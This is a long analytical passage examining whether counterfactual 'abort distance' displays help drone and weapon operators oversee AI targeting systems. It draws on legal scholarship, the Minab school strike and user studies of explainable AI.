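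Wood, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, accepts that learned systems are different but thinks the difference doesn't always matter. The AI pilots that beat humans in the AlphaDogfight Trials, an American contest in simulated air combat, are almost certainly opaque. But their opacity is fairly harmless, because a dogfight between two fighter jets leaves little room for hitting the wrong target. Opacity matters more in a system that picks out vehicles in a town, where the wrong target is easier to hit.

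Even there, Wood thinks people ask for the wrong kind of predictability. Nobody can say in advance what a drone or a soldier will do in an unexplored tunnel, because nobody knows what is in the tunnel. Wood thinks people should ask instead whether someone can predict what the drone will do *if* it meets a locked door or a frightened family.

Wood's answer is a person who knows the particular system very well, as a military dog handler knows a dog. No one can inspect a combat dog's reasons, and it sometimes does unexpected things, but its handler can still tell when it is about to misbehave. An animal psychologist may know far more about why dogs in general behave as they do, but would probably be worse at predicting what this dog will do.

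Wood illustrates the point with a pet, Buddy, who has at least six kinds of sniffing, including one for when there might be food nearby and one for when he knows there is. The second is faster and more frantic, and it means the lead has to go on at once. A stranger told this will reasonably ask what it is faster and more frantic than.

An operator with two hundred missions on one drone might know in the same way that it loses track of people under trees. A newcomer could correctly understand the line "System would abort if a civilian were within 60 metres" and still approve a strike beside an orchard, because nothing in the line is about trees. Wood argues that any explanation short enough for combat will leave out most of the subtle factors behind a decision, and that one including them would take too long to read and might require the operator to be a computer scientist as well as a soldier.

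The bigger danger, for Wood, is what commanders might conclude from having explanations at all. They might move operators from one system to another with little retraining, on the theory that the screen will tell them what they need. They might put people in charge who have never worked closely with the system. And explainability could become a box that officials tick when they approve a weapon for use, whether or not anyone can handle it. (This is a worry about approving systems. Wood isn't describing an operator who ticks a box for each strike.)

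Wood uses the USS Vincennes, which shot down an airliner, as an example of a failure that explanations can't fix. The ship's combat system may have been hard to follow in practice, but all of it could be explained. In Wood's account, the ship shot down the airliner because people and machines worked badly together, as did the units involved, and better communication between them would have prevented it.

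Engineers, on the other hand, have the time and training to use explanations, and Wood wants them to have as many as possible. Abort distances would suit them well, because a developer could compute ten thousand overnight in simulated scenes, sort them and find the forty scenes in which the system would abort only at 6 metres. An operator might never see those forty scenes, or would see them one at a time and under pressure.

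The engineers then have to tell the people in the field what they found. Kwik and Van Engers give the example of the two aircraft that Patriot missiles shot down by mistake in 2003. An investigation found that the designers hadn't looked properly for the system's weaknesses, so the operators never learned about them and couldn't guard against them. Kwik and Van Engers suggest conditional approval, in which reviewers pass a weapon for use but list a few circumstances in which nobody may use it. The commander applies a restriction such as "not within 100 metres of tree cover" before the strike, so nobody has to spend time reading it during the strike.

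Limits like this let armies use imperfect weapons. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons*, a 2024 ethics article, argues that unreliability should affect how, when and where an army uses an autonomous weapon, but it does not support a blanket conclusion about all such weapons. The Department of Defense also requires weapons to have demonstrated appropriate performance and reliability under realistic conditions.

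Another argument is that performance should come first because errors kill people. The Asser Institute explains that a model people can follow is typically simpler, a simpler model predicts less well, and a weapon that predicts less well makes more mistakes. Suppose an opaque model gets 2 proposals in 100 wrong and a readable one gets 5 wrong. Operators would have to use the readable model's explanations to catch three of those five errors just to match the opaque model, and more if they would have caught some of the opaque model's mistakes too.

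Kwik and Van Engers take this argument seriously because better performance could save lives. But they reject it as a complete answer because, on their reading of the law, sacrificing all of a weapon's interpretability for performance would be illegal. They leave the right balance between the two to further debate.

The trade-off is a weak objection to an abort-distance display, though. Searching a neural network for an abort distance doesn't change the network, so the weapon loses no accuracy. The display instead takes up the operator's attention, which is what worries Wood.

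A more serious problem is that this position relies on somebody doing the testing. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) reports that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they test it, and that in practice the battlefield has become a testing ground. The systems are also opaque, so formal methods and simulation can assess them only in part. Wood assumes armed forces that act in good faith, train and test their systems extensively, and set them to avoid false positives even if they miss some real targets. An operator may not need to see the abort distance if those assumptions hold, but otherwise the operator may be the first or last person able to notice that the distance is wrong.

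Handlers are also expensive. Wood wants a dedicated person for each AI-enabled combat system or small group of them, trained alongside it from early on, but also mentions American plans for thousands of new autonomous systems within two years. Unlike a dog, a drone can also get a software update overnight, which could make an operator's sense of how it behaves out of date. A freshly computed number might then be worth having.

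### A precise number can mislead

The system proposes a strike only after its own distance check has found no civilian within 60 metres. An operator who approves because the screen shows a civilian at 75 metres has only repeated that check, and will get the same answer every time unless the civilian has moved or the readings have changed. The comparison doesn't answer the much harder questions of whether the vehicle really is a launcher, whether anyone is inside it and whether destroying it is worth the risk. But it is quick and feels like a check, so a tired operator could easily make it and skip the other questions.

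Research on military decision aids gives some support to the worry that numbers turn a judgement into a comparison like this. Puscas doubts that a figure such as 87 per cent helps operators, and notes that the same estimate could appear as 13 per cent uncertainty, so someone has to choose which to show. An engineer whom Puscas interviewed dismissed such displays as an AI that "mimics a relationship with the human via numbers". The same choice arises with an abort distance. If a person is standing 75 metres from the vehicle and the abort distance is 60 metres, the display could read "15 metres from aborting", which sounds like a close call, or "civilian 25 per cent beyond the abort distance", which sounds comfortable.

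Puscas also lists more general faults of explanations, largely from research on explainable AI outside the military. Explanations can reinforce a mistaken idea of how the system works, give people too much detail, or persuade them when they should be checking. Different users may also interpret the same explanation differently. A demand for "readily understandable" interfaces can make this worse if designers take it as a demand for simplicity. Puscas reports that many specialists in the design of complex systems think a simplified display hides complexity from the user without reducing it. That concern applies to a display that shows only one number in metres, which is about as simple as a display can get.

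Wood takes an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who was writing about explanations in general. An image classifier processed a picture of a dog. One heat map showed which parts of the picture counted as evidence that the animal was a Siberian husky, and another showed which parts counted as evidence that it was a transverse flute. The two maps were remarkably similar, but anyone who saw only the husky map would have thought that the classifier was relying on sensible parts of the picture.

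The abort distance has this weakness because it would be 60 metres whether the vehicle was a launcher or a water tanker that the system had mistaken for one.

Wood then applies the lesson to combat. An operator who has watched a system do well in many settings, and has come to treat its explanations as something like justifications for its choice of targets, may not notice when an explanation is faulty. If the explanation also leaves out whatever the AI is likely to get wrong, the operator has no real chance to intervene with confidence. Wood adds that explanations could be done well. Neither Wood nor Puscas discusses abort distances, so applying their warnings to such displays is an inference, though a small one.

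Some critics of autonomous weapons object more broadly to replacing judgement with calculation. Kwik and Van Engers describe sceptics who argue that only a human can make certain decisions, such as whether a civilian who approaches aggressively is really a threat, because soldiers make them by intuition and can't fully explain how. A threshold in metres is an attempt to do without that intuition. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, Guyot and Moyes (2026) call on states to stop using AI-driven target recommendations until there are international rules. They want those rules to prevent AI from being the primary basis for life-and-death decisions. These critics object to the recommendation itself, and would not necessarily agree on how a screen should explain one.

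Defenders of the display argue, reasonably, that errors are easier to spot in a precise statement than in a vague one. If the video shows two people and the text mentions one civilian, the operator learns that the system has missed somebody. If the line reads "System would abort if a civilian were within 6 metres", anyone who knows the weapon will be alarmed at how short that distance is. A green label reading "Low civilian risk" gives the operator nothing specific to check. The system also applies the same threshold whether or not the screen shows it, and an operator who can't see it has no way to disagree with it.

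That reply works only if operators use the number to question whether the machine has perceived the scene correctly. Kwik and Van Engers say that explanations should be accurate as well as persuasive, so that trust comes from a mature understanding of the system and not from blind faith. An abort distance could meet this sensible requirement and still mislead, because an operator may take the 60 metres as a statement about who is safe, even if it is exactly right about what the software would do.

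### Four questions of fact

Experiments can't settle the moral part of this disagreement. Minor and colleagues, for example, say that people should understand a weapon before they are responsible for its effects, which is a moral claim and not a prediction that understanding will reduce mistakes. But the case for showing operators an abort distance also depends on four questions that evidence could answer.

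1. *Does the number match the danger?* If 60 metres reflects how far the weapon's fragments fly and how well the sensors locate people, the operator learns something about the civilian's risk. If it is a by-product of the training data, the operator learns only about the software, and an engineer should have seen the number first.

2. *Do people understand it?* The display is supposed to let a supervisor foresee what the system will do. Someone who reads "would abort if" as a promise to keep checking will foresee the wrong thing. Wood's stranger had an accurate explanation of Buddy's sniffing and could do nothing with it, so being able to repeat the sentence back isn't a sufficient test.

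3. *Does it help them catch errors and intervene in time?* Wood's position would look much weaker if operators with ordinary training stopped more wrong strikes with the display than without it, while still letting the sound ones through. It would look stronger if only experienced handlers benefited, or if the time spent reading cost more strikes than it saved.

4. *Does it anchor or reassure?* Someone who has just read "60 metres" may settle on a safe distance close to 60 without working one out. And a civilian who is 15 metres outside the line could look like a narrow escape, which ought to prompt a second look, or like proof that the safeguards work.

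## Whether the stated distance matches the real danger

A counterfactual describes how a system responds to its inputs, so the line in the opening scene means that the system would abort if its *reading* of the civilian's distance were under 60 metres. The present reading is 75 metres, but the civilian may be nearer or farther away.

### Errors in the readings

Suppose the errors in measured distance follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 12 metres, so that about two thirds of readings fall within 12 metres of the truth. The civilian's reading is 15 metres above the threshold, which is 15/12 = 1.25 standard deviations. An error at least that large, in that direction, happens about 11 per cent of the time. There is thus about an 11 per cent chance that the person is already inside 60 metres. (This assumes that nobody had other reasons to expect the person nearer or farther away.)

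The 12 metres may also cover only the error in the civilian's position. If the system's estimate of the vehicle's position has an independent error of the same size, the standard deviation of the distance between them rises to about 17 metres, and the 11 per cent becomes 19 per cent.

The sentence on the screen can also be false. A person who is really 50 metres from the vehicle will be read as more than 60 metres away about one time in five, and the system will then go ahead. For a person at exactly 60 metres, this will happen half the time.

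Averaging several readings helps if their errors are independent. The average of four readings has a standard deviation of 6 metres, which cuts the 11 per cent to less than 1 per cent. But averaging does not reduce an error that all four share, such as a map that is off by 10 metres.

People also move, and a civilian walking towards the vehicle at 1.5 metres a second closes the 15-metre gap in 10 seconds. If the picture is four seconds old, that person is probably nearer to 69 metres away than 75, and the chance of their being inside 60 metres is about 23 per cent. If the weapon then takes 20 seconds to arrive, the same person could be 45 metres from the vehicle at impact, even if every reading at launch was perfect.

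The system may also fail to detect some people. Suppose three people are near the vehicle and the system detects each independently with probability 0.9. It detects all three with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, so it has a 27 per cent chance of missing at least one.

A detection rate of 0.9 may be too high. According to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, the American military's AI targeting platform, Maven, identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven was correct less than 30 per cent of the time. Identifying objects is a different task from finding people, and the platform has presumably changed. But a system that found people only 60 per cent of the time would miss at least one of the three in 78 per cent of cases.

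Independence is also a convenient assumption. Three people sheltering under one tree are likely to be missed or found together. If they always are, the chance of missing at least one falls from 27 per cent to 10 per cent, but the chance of missing all three rises from 0.1 per cent to 10 per cent.

None of this affects the margin on the screen, which is 15 metres whether the standard deviation is 2 metres or 12.

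The threshold itself may also be wrong. Under the Georgia Tech prototype's hypothetical radii, a civilian 75 metres away would be outside the danger area of a Hellfire missile but deep inside that of a 500-pound bomb, so an operator would learn very little about that civilian's risk from a 60-metre threshold that ignored the choice of weapon. The risk also depends on the target, because American tools for estimating collateral damage often leave out secondary explosions, which could add to the danger if the vehicle is a launcher full of rockets.

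An army could test its threshold by comparing the harm it predicted with the actual harm to people. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, considers this kind of follow-up more important than whether a human or a machine makes the decision. He told O'Connor (2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*) that without it, a military can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

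### Counterfactuals that are true but useless

In the examples so far, the system has received distance as a separate input. Many neural networks take raw images instead, and the smallest change to an image that reverses a decision may have nothing to do with distance.

Since 2014, researchers have used essentially the same search to produce adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but a network confidently misclassifies them. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, show that finding a counterfactual and finding an adversarial example are formally equivalent problems.

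For the strike, the search might return an image of the same road, with the same vehicle and the same civilian 75 metres away, but with a faint speckle that makes the system abort. This counterfactual is valid, but an operator cannot use it. It should still worry an engineer, because it means the decision has a 15-metre margin in the civilian's distance but almost no margin against small changes to the image.

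Wachter and colleagues knew about the resemblance and gave two reasons not to worry about it. They argued that work on adversarial examples used unsuitable measures of distance, which favour tiny changes to many inputs at once. They also argued that the altered images don't come from the space of real images, and so don't describe a possible world.

Browne and Swift reject both reasons. They point to experiments in which changing a single pixel was usually enough to make a network misclassify an image, so limiting the number of changes doesn't solve the problem. Other researchers printed adversarial images and photographed them with poor cameras, and the networks still misclassified them. Someone could therefore place such images where a system will encounter them, and an enemy in a war would have a reason to do so.

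Their explanation is that a useful counterfactual has inputs that mean something to the reader. People know what an income or an exam score is, but not what a single pixel means. "60 metres" meets this standard well.

A designer still has to convert pixels to metres. One way is to paste an imaginary civilian into the image and move the figure closer until the system aborts, but the resulting distance could depend on the figure's clothes or shadow. Another is to use separate software to estimate the distance first, which brings back the measurement errors. With either method, the search may put the imaginary civilian somewhere no one could stand, such as inside a wall, just as the earlier two-variable formula produced an impossible confidence of 140 per cent.

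Several realistic counterfactuals can also be true at once. The system might also abort when its confidence that the vehicle is a launcher falls below 80 per cent, or when its latest image is more than 30 seconds old. If its confidence is now 81 per cent and the image is 26 seconds old, the three margins are 15 metres, one percentage point and four seconds.

Again, which reading is closest to its limit depends on the measure. If a designer converted them all to time, the image would reach its age limit first, since the civilian needs ten seconds to reach the circle. Or the designer could compare the chance of a mistake behind each reading. There is an 11 per cent chance that the civilian is really inside 60 metres. If the system's confidence figures are accurate, there is a 19 per cent chance that the vehicle isn't a launcher, so a display that shows only the distance leaves out the more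 likely mistake.

### Why no fixed distance can settle proportionality

The law of war doesn't set a safe distance. Under the rule of proportionality in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, an attack is unlawful if the civilian deaths, injuries and property damage expected from it would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.

The military advantage and the expected civilian harm can both change while the distance stays the same. A commander might reasonably accept some risk to a civilian 75 metres away if the launcher is about to fire on a city, but the same risk may be excessive if the launcher has broken down and its crew has gone. The expected harm would also be different for one adult behind a concrete wall than for a full school bus at that distance.

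A designer could let the distance vary with the importance of the target, much as the Georgia Tech governor varied how much damage it allowed. That would be closer to the law, but somebody would have to decide in advance how many metres to adjust the distance for an important target. The Red Cross commentary on the treaty instead gives commanders a fairly broad margin of judgement, to be used with common sense and good faith.

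Before proportionality is considered, the attacker must take feasible precautions to avoid or reduce civilian harm, even if that harm wouldn't be excessive. If the civilian at 75 metres is walking away and the vehicle is staying where it is, waiting a minute may be such a precaution, but comparing that distance with 60 metres gives the operator no reason to wait.

The attacker must also verify that the target is a military objective. Sari points out that this must come first, because the proportionality rule applies only to attacks on military objectives. He breaks verification into gathering information, assessing its reliability, determining the target's legal status and singling out the particular person or object. An abort distance helps with none of these steps, since it concerns people near the target and presupposes that the target itself is a military objective.

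During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to turn such judgements into numbers with the Hamlet Evaluation System, which scored villages on measures such as enemy presence and government control. The statistics were innovative, but they relied on subjective reports and manipulated data, and they failed to capture conditions on the ground. The general mistake, which critics call the McNamara fallacy after the defence secretary of the time, is to attend to whatever can be measured and treat the rest as if it didn't matter.

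A more recent American policy more closely resembles an abort distance. The "non-combatant casualty cut-off value" was the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needed approval from someone more senior. In some operations it was zero. It was meant to trigger further review, not to define how many deaths the law allowed. Some legal scholars argue that it nevertheless influenced what counted as acceptable and drew attention away from the duty to avoid harm. By 2018 the Pentagon had dropped these values from its doctrine, saying they were ineffective.

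An abort distance could change in the same way, starting as a software setting and becoming a definition of who is safe. But the research on targeting is mostly legal and historical, and it concerns casualty estimates instead of distances. It gives a reason to expect the problem but doesn't measure how often operators would make this mistake. A fixed distance can also be useful as a minimum. An army could forbid strikes within 60 metres of any civilian, as long as its officers still make the legal assessment for everyone beyond that.

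### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media put it at 168 children and 14 adults, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. The US military's regional command received the investigators' findings in April, but the Pentagon had not published them by 26 November, so accounts of the cause come from the press and rely largely on unnamed officials.

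These accounts agree that the United States was working from old information. The site was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval base. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence separated the school building from the base by 2016. It also reported in March that people briefed on the inquiry still didn't know who had failed to verify the data.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an intelligence analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019. The analyst used a tool that had no link to the official target database, and the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. CNN's sources, as reported in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, said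 analysts hadn't managed to update all the information before the strikes began.

The role of AI is less clear. The US military used Maven to help select targets in the campaign, and O'Connor lists over-reliance on AI, outdated intelligence and ignored warnings among the causes that news organisations have reported. But Just Security reported during the preliminary inquiry that officials considered an AI error unlikely. Former officials quoted by Semafor also blamed people, according to Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026). Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, groups Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan, a 2015 strike on a medical facility that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike that killed ten civilians.

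Lawyers disagree about the legal consequences. Human Rights Watch's March statement, *Iran* (2026), treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. A UN fact-finding mission later concluded that the United States had committed war crimes. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) is also critical.

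No report mentions an abort-distance display, and a missile strike on a building from a target list is very different from an operator watching a civilian through a drone's camera, but the case is relevant because of the kind of error it involved. Software might check each proposed strike against a database of protected sites and print, "System would abort if a school were within 200 metres. Nearest school: 900 metres." If the target is a school that the database lists as a naval building, both sentences correctly describe what the software would do with its inputs, even though the true distance to the nearest school is zero.

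The screen would show a margin of 700 metres, so this would look like one of the safer strikes on the list. Better sensors or a finer search wouldn't change the figure, because the mistake is in the file the calculation starts from.

A message such as "System would abort if this building were a school" would at least prompt operators to ask whether the building is a school. But a search that changes only distances can't produce that message. A search that could also change categories would need some measure of how big a change it is to turn a naval building into a school, and would probably rank it well behind moving something a few hundred metres. An abort distance is calculated with assumptions like the building's category held fixed, and Lewis told O'Connor that civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged".

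### Adding what the number leaves out

Defenders of the display have a reasonable reply, which is that it could show more information, starting with the uncertainty in the distance. With a standard deviation of 12 metres, the line for the opening scene could read, "Civilian at 75 metres (95 per cent range: 51 to 99). Chance of already being inside 60 metres: 11 per cent." An operator can see at once that 60 metres lies within the range. But the range is accurate only if the 12-metre figure is, and a sensor that works worse under trees needs a wider range there.

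The display could also show the age of the data, but the designer has to choose the right date. Staff looked at the Minab building more than once, so "last reviewed" might have shown a fairly recent date. The imagery was seven years old, according to a New York Times report cited by The Decoder. An operator needs the date of the evidence, and preferably a separate date for each important fact, such as the building's location and use.

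The Decoder notes that American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. If half the entries in a database carry a warning about their age, operators will learn to ignore it. Making age an abort condition might work better, so that the system can't propose a strike on a building until someone has looked at a recent image.

The most useful addition to the display may be a list of what nobody has checked. American doctrine includes an optional step, target vetting, in which analysts check the intelligence behind a target, and it is unclear whether anyone did this for Minab. Two Israeli officials told The Washington Post (2026) that nobody had cross-checked this target with the Israeli military. The school wasn't hard to find. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes what anyone could have seen online. Some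 targeting experts now want software to compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and pass any conflicts to a person.

The same approach works for people the sensors may have missed. American planners already have tables that estimate how many civilians are in a given kind of place. If the estimate is six people for this street at this hour and the screen shows one, the operator has a reason to ask for another camera pass.

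A list of missing checks can include only the checks somebody thought of. Software with no link to the 2019 note couldn't have displayed it, although it could have listed the intelligence databases it wasn't linked to. Someone also has to request these features, and Lewis says militaries rarely ask for tools that prevent civilian harm.

More lines on the screen also take longer to read. Research on how drivers respond when a car reports a failing sensor gives some idea of how supervisors respond to such warnings, but an operator with ten seconds can't investigate the history of a target file. The range and the age of the latest image belong on the live display. The date of the target file and the list of missing checks would be more useful hours or days earlier, when shown to the people who decide whether a building goes on the target list.

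## Whether people understand explanations that name a quantity

An operator who understands "System would abort if a civilian were within 60 metres" should be able to predict what the system will do if the civilian is at a different distance. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested this understanding with house prices, loans and blood alcohol limits. Most of their participants were lay people working online at their own pace, with at most a small bonus at stake, whereas a weapon crew would have more training and much less time.

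### Quantities and categories

Distance is a continuous quantity, like weight or time, whereas a category, such as whether an engine is on or off, has only a few possible values. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, tested whether people learn equally well about continuous quantities and categories. They invented an app, SafeLimit, that uses a standard formula to decide whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The formula has three continuous inputs (units of alcohol, body weight and length of the drinking session) and two categories (gender, and whether the stomach is full or empty).

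The 127 participants first guessed whether the app would put each of 40 invented drinkers over or under the limit, and saw the right answer after each guess. One group also saw a counterfactual, for example that Sarah would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4. A second group saw a causal explanation, for example that Sarah was over the limit because she drank 4 units. The third group saw only the right answer. To test what they had learned, everyone then made the same guess about 40 new drinkers, without feedback or explanations. At the end they rated their satisfaction and trust.

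| Group | Correct answers, both rounds | Satisfaction (8 to 40) | Trust (8 to 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal explanation | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Result only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group was significantly more accurate than the group with no explanation, but it got fewer than two more answers right out of 40, on a task where guessing would average 20. The paper reports an effect size of d = 0.22, but its means and standard deviations imply about 0.6, which is usually called a medium effect. The causal group's accuracy was between the other two groups' and didn't differ significantly from either.

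The counterfactual group did, though, trust the app much more than the causal group did (d = 0.88) and was more satisfied (d = 0.76), but it was not significantly more accurate. Neither of its ratings was significantly higher than in the group given no explanation. Operators might similarly prefer an abort distance to a plain reason, such as "Strike proposed: nearest civilian 75 metres away", but learn little more from the distance.

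The kind of input affected accuracy more than the kind of explanation did. In the second round, participants were more accurate on questions about gender than on any of the three quantities (d from 0.78 to 0.96), and more accurate on full or empty stomachs than on weight or drinking time (d = 0.44 for both). Their accuracy had improved since the first round on the two categories but not on the three quantities.

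People found it harder to learn how a quantity affects a decision, and the pattern was much the same whichever explanation they had seen, or if they had seen none. This is discouraging for a display that names a distance, but counterfactuals about quantities were no worse than other explanations of them.

Warren and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the number of possible values a feature can take. People did better on units of alcohol, which took only four values in the materials, than on weight, which took 36, or drinking time, which took 60. Warren, Byrne and Keane later published an extended paper on the distinction, *Categorical and Continuous Features in Counterfactual Explanations of AI Systems* (2024).

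A designer who replaced "60 metres" with "too close" because of this result would leave the operator not knowing how close a civilian must be for the system to abort. "Too close" is the system's verdict, whereas participants could see a drinker's gender before the app decided anything.

A more useful category would be one the operator can check on the video, such as whether the civilian is on the vehicle's side of the road. If the system works in metres, though, that category is only roughly right and could be wrong for someone standing at the kerb. Another option is to keep the number but divide distance into a few bands, such as under 60 metres, 60 to 80, and over 80. Operators would then have three values to learn, closer to the four values of units than to the 36 of weight. This goes well beyond what the 2022 experiment tested, since its two categories were not made by dividing a number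 into bands.

### A single value or a range

The strongest evidence for ranges comes from VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*. They gave 252 people explanations of why an algorithm had rejected a series of loan applications. Half saw single values that would have led to approval, such as an income of $854, and the other half saw ranges, such as $412 to $1,013.

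Each participant answered twelve questions with an explanation on the screen. In four, they had to say which of three changes was most likely to get the application approved. In another four, they made a prediction about an altered application. In the last four, they saw an approved application and had to say which detail, if changed slightly, was most likely to lead to a rejection. People shown ranges averaged 9.2 correct answers, against 5.5 for people shown single values. This is a very large effect (partial eta squared 0.47), with the type of explanation accounting for nearly half of the variation in scores that the other factors didn't explain.

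Ranges helped with all three kinds of question. The last kind, which asks which input is nearest to its limit, is the most relevant to a near-miss display. An operator would answer the same question by noticing that a strike has 15 metres to spare on the civilian's distance but only one percentage point on identifying the vehicle.

Participants' written comments suggest why ranges worked. Of the 125 people given explanations with single values, 45 described judging whether an application looked close to those values. They could not know how close was close enough, and an application very near the values can still be on the wrong side of the decision boundary. Of the 127 people given ranges, 59 described checking whether each value fell inside its range, which is much more reliable.

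The size of the effect should be interpreted with care, however, because a range contains more information than a single value, and participants could often read the answer straight off it. The experiment shows that people can use a range in front of them, but it didn't test whether they remember anything about the system once the range is gone. It also had no group without explanations, so it is unclear how much a single value helped, if at all.

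Röber and colleagues did include such a group, and they also tested what people had learned. They recruited 236 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to estimate house prices with help from an AI model. The four conditions were no explanation, feature importance scores (how much each detail of the house contributed to the predicted price), point counterfactuals and interval counterfactuals. In the abstract, they call this a within-subjects design, which would mean that everyone tried all four. But in the methods section, they describe randomly assigning each person to one of the four, so the comparisons are between different groups of people.

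Both kinds of counterfactual described changes to the house that would have lowered the AI's predicted price by 50,000. An abort distance measures how close a system came to the point where its decision flips, and a house price has no such point. The explanations were more like a guide to how much an extra bathroom or a larger garden adds to the predicted price.

In the first part, participants saw 20 houses, each with ten details, the AI's prediction and any explanation their group received. They estimated each house's true price and then learned what it was. The interval group's errors were roughly a sixth of a standard deviation smaller than those of the group with no explanation. The points and feature importance groups also did slightly better than this group, but the differences were not significant (p = 0.08 and 0.16, respectively).

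The three kinds of explanation didn't differ significantly from one another, although the abstract presents intervals as clearly better than the other two. If intervals just reach statistical significance and points just miss it, that is very weak evidence that intervals are better.

The second part was closer to a supervisor's task. Participants saw 20 new houses without the AI's prediction or an explanation, and estimated both the true price and the price the AI would predict. The explanations had helped a little while they were on the screen, but without them no group was significantly better at either task than the group that had been given no explanation.

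The SafeLimit participants did get slightly better at predicting the app's answers, perhaps because they only had to say which side of a limit a person was on, while the house-price participants had to guess a number. Predicting an abort is more like the SafeLimit task, so the house-price result may understate how much abort distances would help operators do it.

In the third part, participants chose for each of 30 houses whether to use the AI's price or their own, and more accurate prices improved their chance of winning a £50 gift card. People who had seen intervals chose the AI significantly more often than people who had seen no explanation, while the other two groups didn't. (The estimated effect is enormous, at 3.99 in log-odds, or about 54 times the odds for a given person. Perhaps many participants chose the same way nearly every time.)

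For half of these houses, the researchers hid three of the ten details. People in every group then chose the AI most of the time, and the difference between the groups disappeared. Operators also rarely have all the relevant information, so if the house-price result applies to them, they may rely on the system whatever explanation is on the screen.

Relying on the AI was usually sensible in this experiment, because people tended to make larger errors on their own. But Röber and colleagues didn't vary the AI's accuracy, so they couldn't test whether intervals lead people to trust it more only when it is accurate. Testing that requires experiments in which researchers deliberately insert errors into the AI's output.

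On balance, these two studies support "within 60 metres" over "at 60 metres". An operator can check the first by asking whether the civilian is within that distance, but with the second may have to guess whether 55 or 63 metres is close enough to count.

But an operator who checks ranges as the loan participants did would probably conclude from an incomplete range, such as "between 50 and 60 metres", that a civilian at 40 metres wouldn't stop the strike.

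### Sentences, pictures and sliders

VanNostrand and colleagues also varied the format of the loan explanations. Some participants saw a table, some a sentence and some a set of number lines with the values marked. The format didn't significantly affect how many questions they got right, but it did affect their speed. People with number lines took 6.0 minutes on average to answer the twelve questions, and people with sentences took 8.2.

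That is about 30 seconds per question with a picture and 41 with a sentence, while the Patriot operators of 2003 had ten seconds in total. Operators should be faster with an abort distance, because it involves one quantity and each loan explanation covered four. Even so, a circle on a map looks like a better choice than a sentence when time is short.

Pictures may also make people more confident than they should be. People given single values instead of ranges were noticeably less confident in their predictions when the values appeared in tables or sentences, but not when they appeared on number lines. A dot on a line gives no more information than the same number in a sentence, so some of the confidence of people who saw single dots was probably misplaced.

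A designer could also let operators explore, for example by dragging the civilian around the map to see where the system would abort. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues tested a form of this in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, with 64 students on technical courses. The students had 30 minutes to work out how an abstract model used inputs labelled with letters, and each click produced ten counterfactuals. The program kept the search settings fixed for one group and changed them at random for another. The third group had sliders to control which inputs the counterfactuals would change.

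The students with sliders explored about twice as much as those with fixed settings but understood the model no better, with all three groups averaging between 7.4 and 7.7 out of 10 on the test. The slider group also found the task more frustrating and more mentally demanding (14.6 against 10.1 for fixed settings on a standard workload questionnaire). Students with fixed settings rated their own understanding of the algorithm higher, at 4.3 out of 7 against 3.1 for the slider group.

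With about 21 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. All three groups could ask for as many new counterfactuals as they liked, so the experiment tested the effect of controlling the search, not whether exploring is better than reading a fixed statement. Still, the extra workload from the sliders is a good reason to leave them out of a live weapon display. They would fit better in training, where an operator has half an hour and can make mistakes safely.

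### "Even if" statements

There is less evidence on semifactuals. In *The Utility of "Even if..." Semifactual Explanation to Optimise Positive Outcomes*, Kenny and Huang asked 15 people to rate the usefulness of explanations of loan decisions from 1 to 5. When the bank had approved the loan, people preferred semifactuals, such as being told that they could halve their down payment and still get the money, to counterfactuals (3.6 against 2.3). When the bank had refused, they strongly preferred counterfactuals (4.5 against 2.6).

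The pattern makes sense for borrowers, who want to know how to get a loan or a better one. But a proposed strike is not good or bad news for an operator the way a loan decision is for a borrower, so it is hard to say which half of the result applies.

Aryal and Keane ran two similar studies, also with 15 people each. In one, participants chose between a plain semifactual and one that gave a reason, for example that a larger loan would still be approved because the applicant has a fair credit score. They chose the version with the reason 69 per cent of the time for accepted loans and 80 per cent for refused ones. In the other, participants mostly preferred the semifactuals that the program scored as better, by similar margins.

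These three small studies measured what people find useful, and the SafeLimit results show that this can be a poor guide to what they learn. Operators might like an explanation such as "Even if the civilian were 14 metres closer, the system would still propose the strike" without getting any better at predicting what the system will do.

People might even learn the wrong thing from semifactuals. Aryal and Keane cite older psychological experiments in which semifactuals weakened people's belief that one thing had caused another. An operator who reads that 14 metres would make no difference may conclude that distance hardly matters to the system, even though two more metres would stop the strike.

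### Reading too much into an explanation

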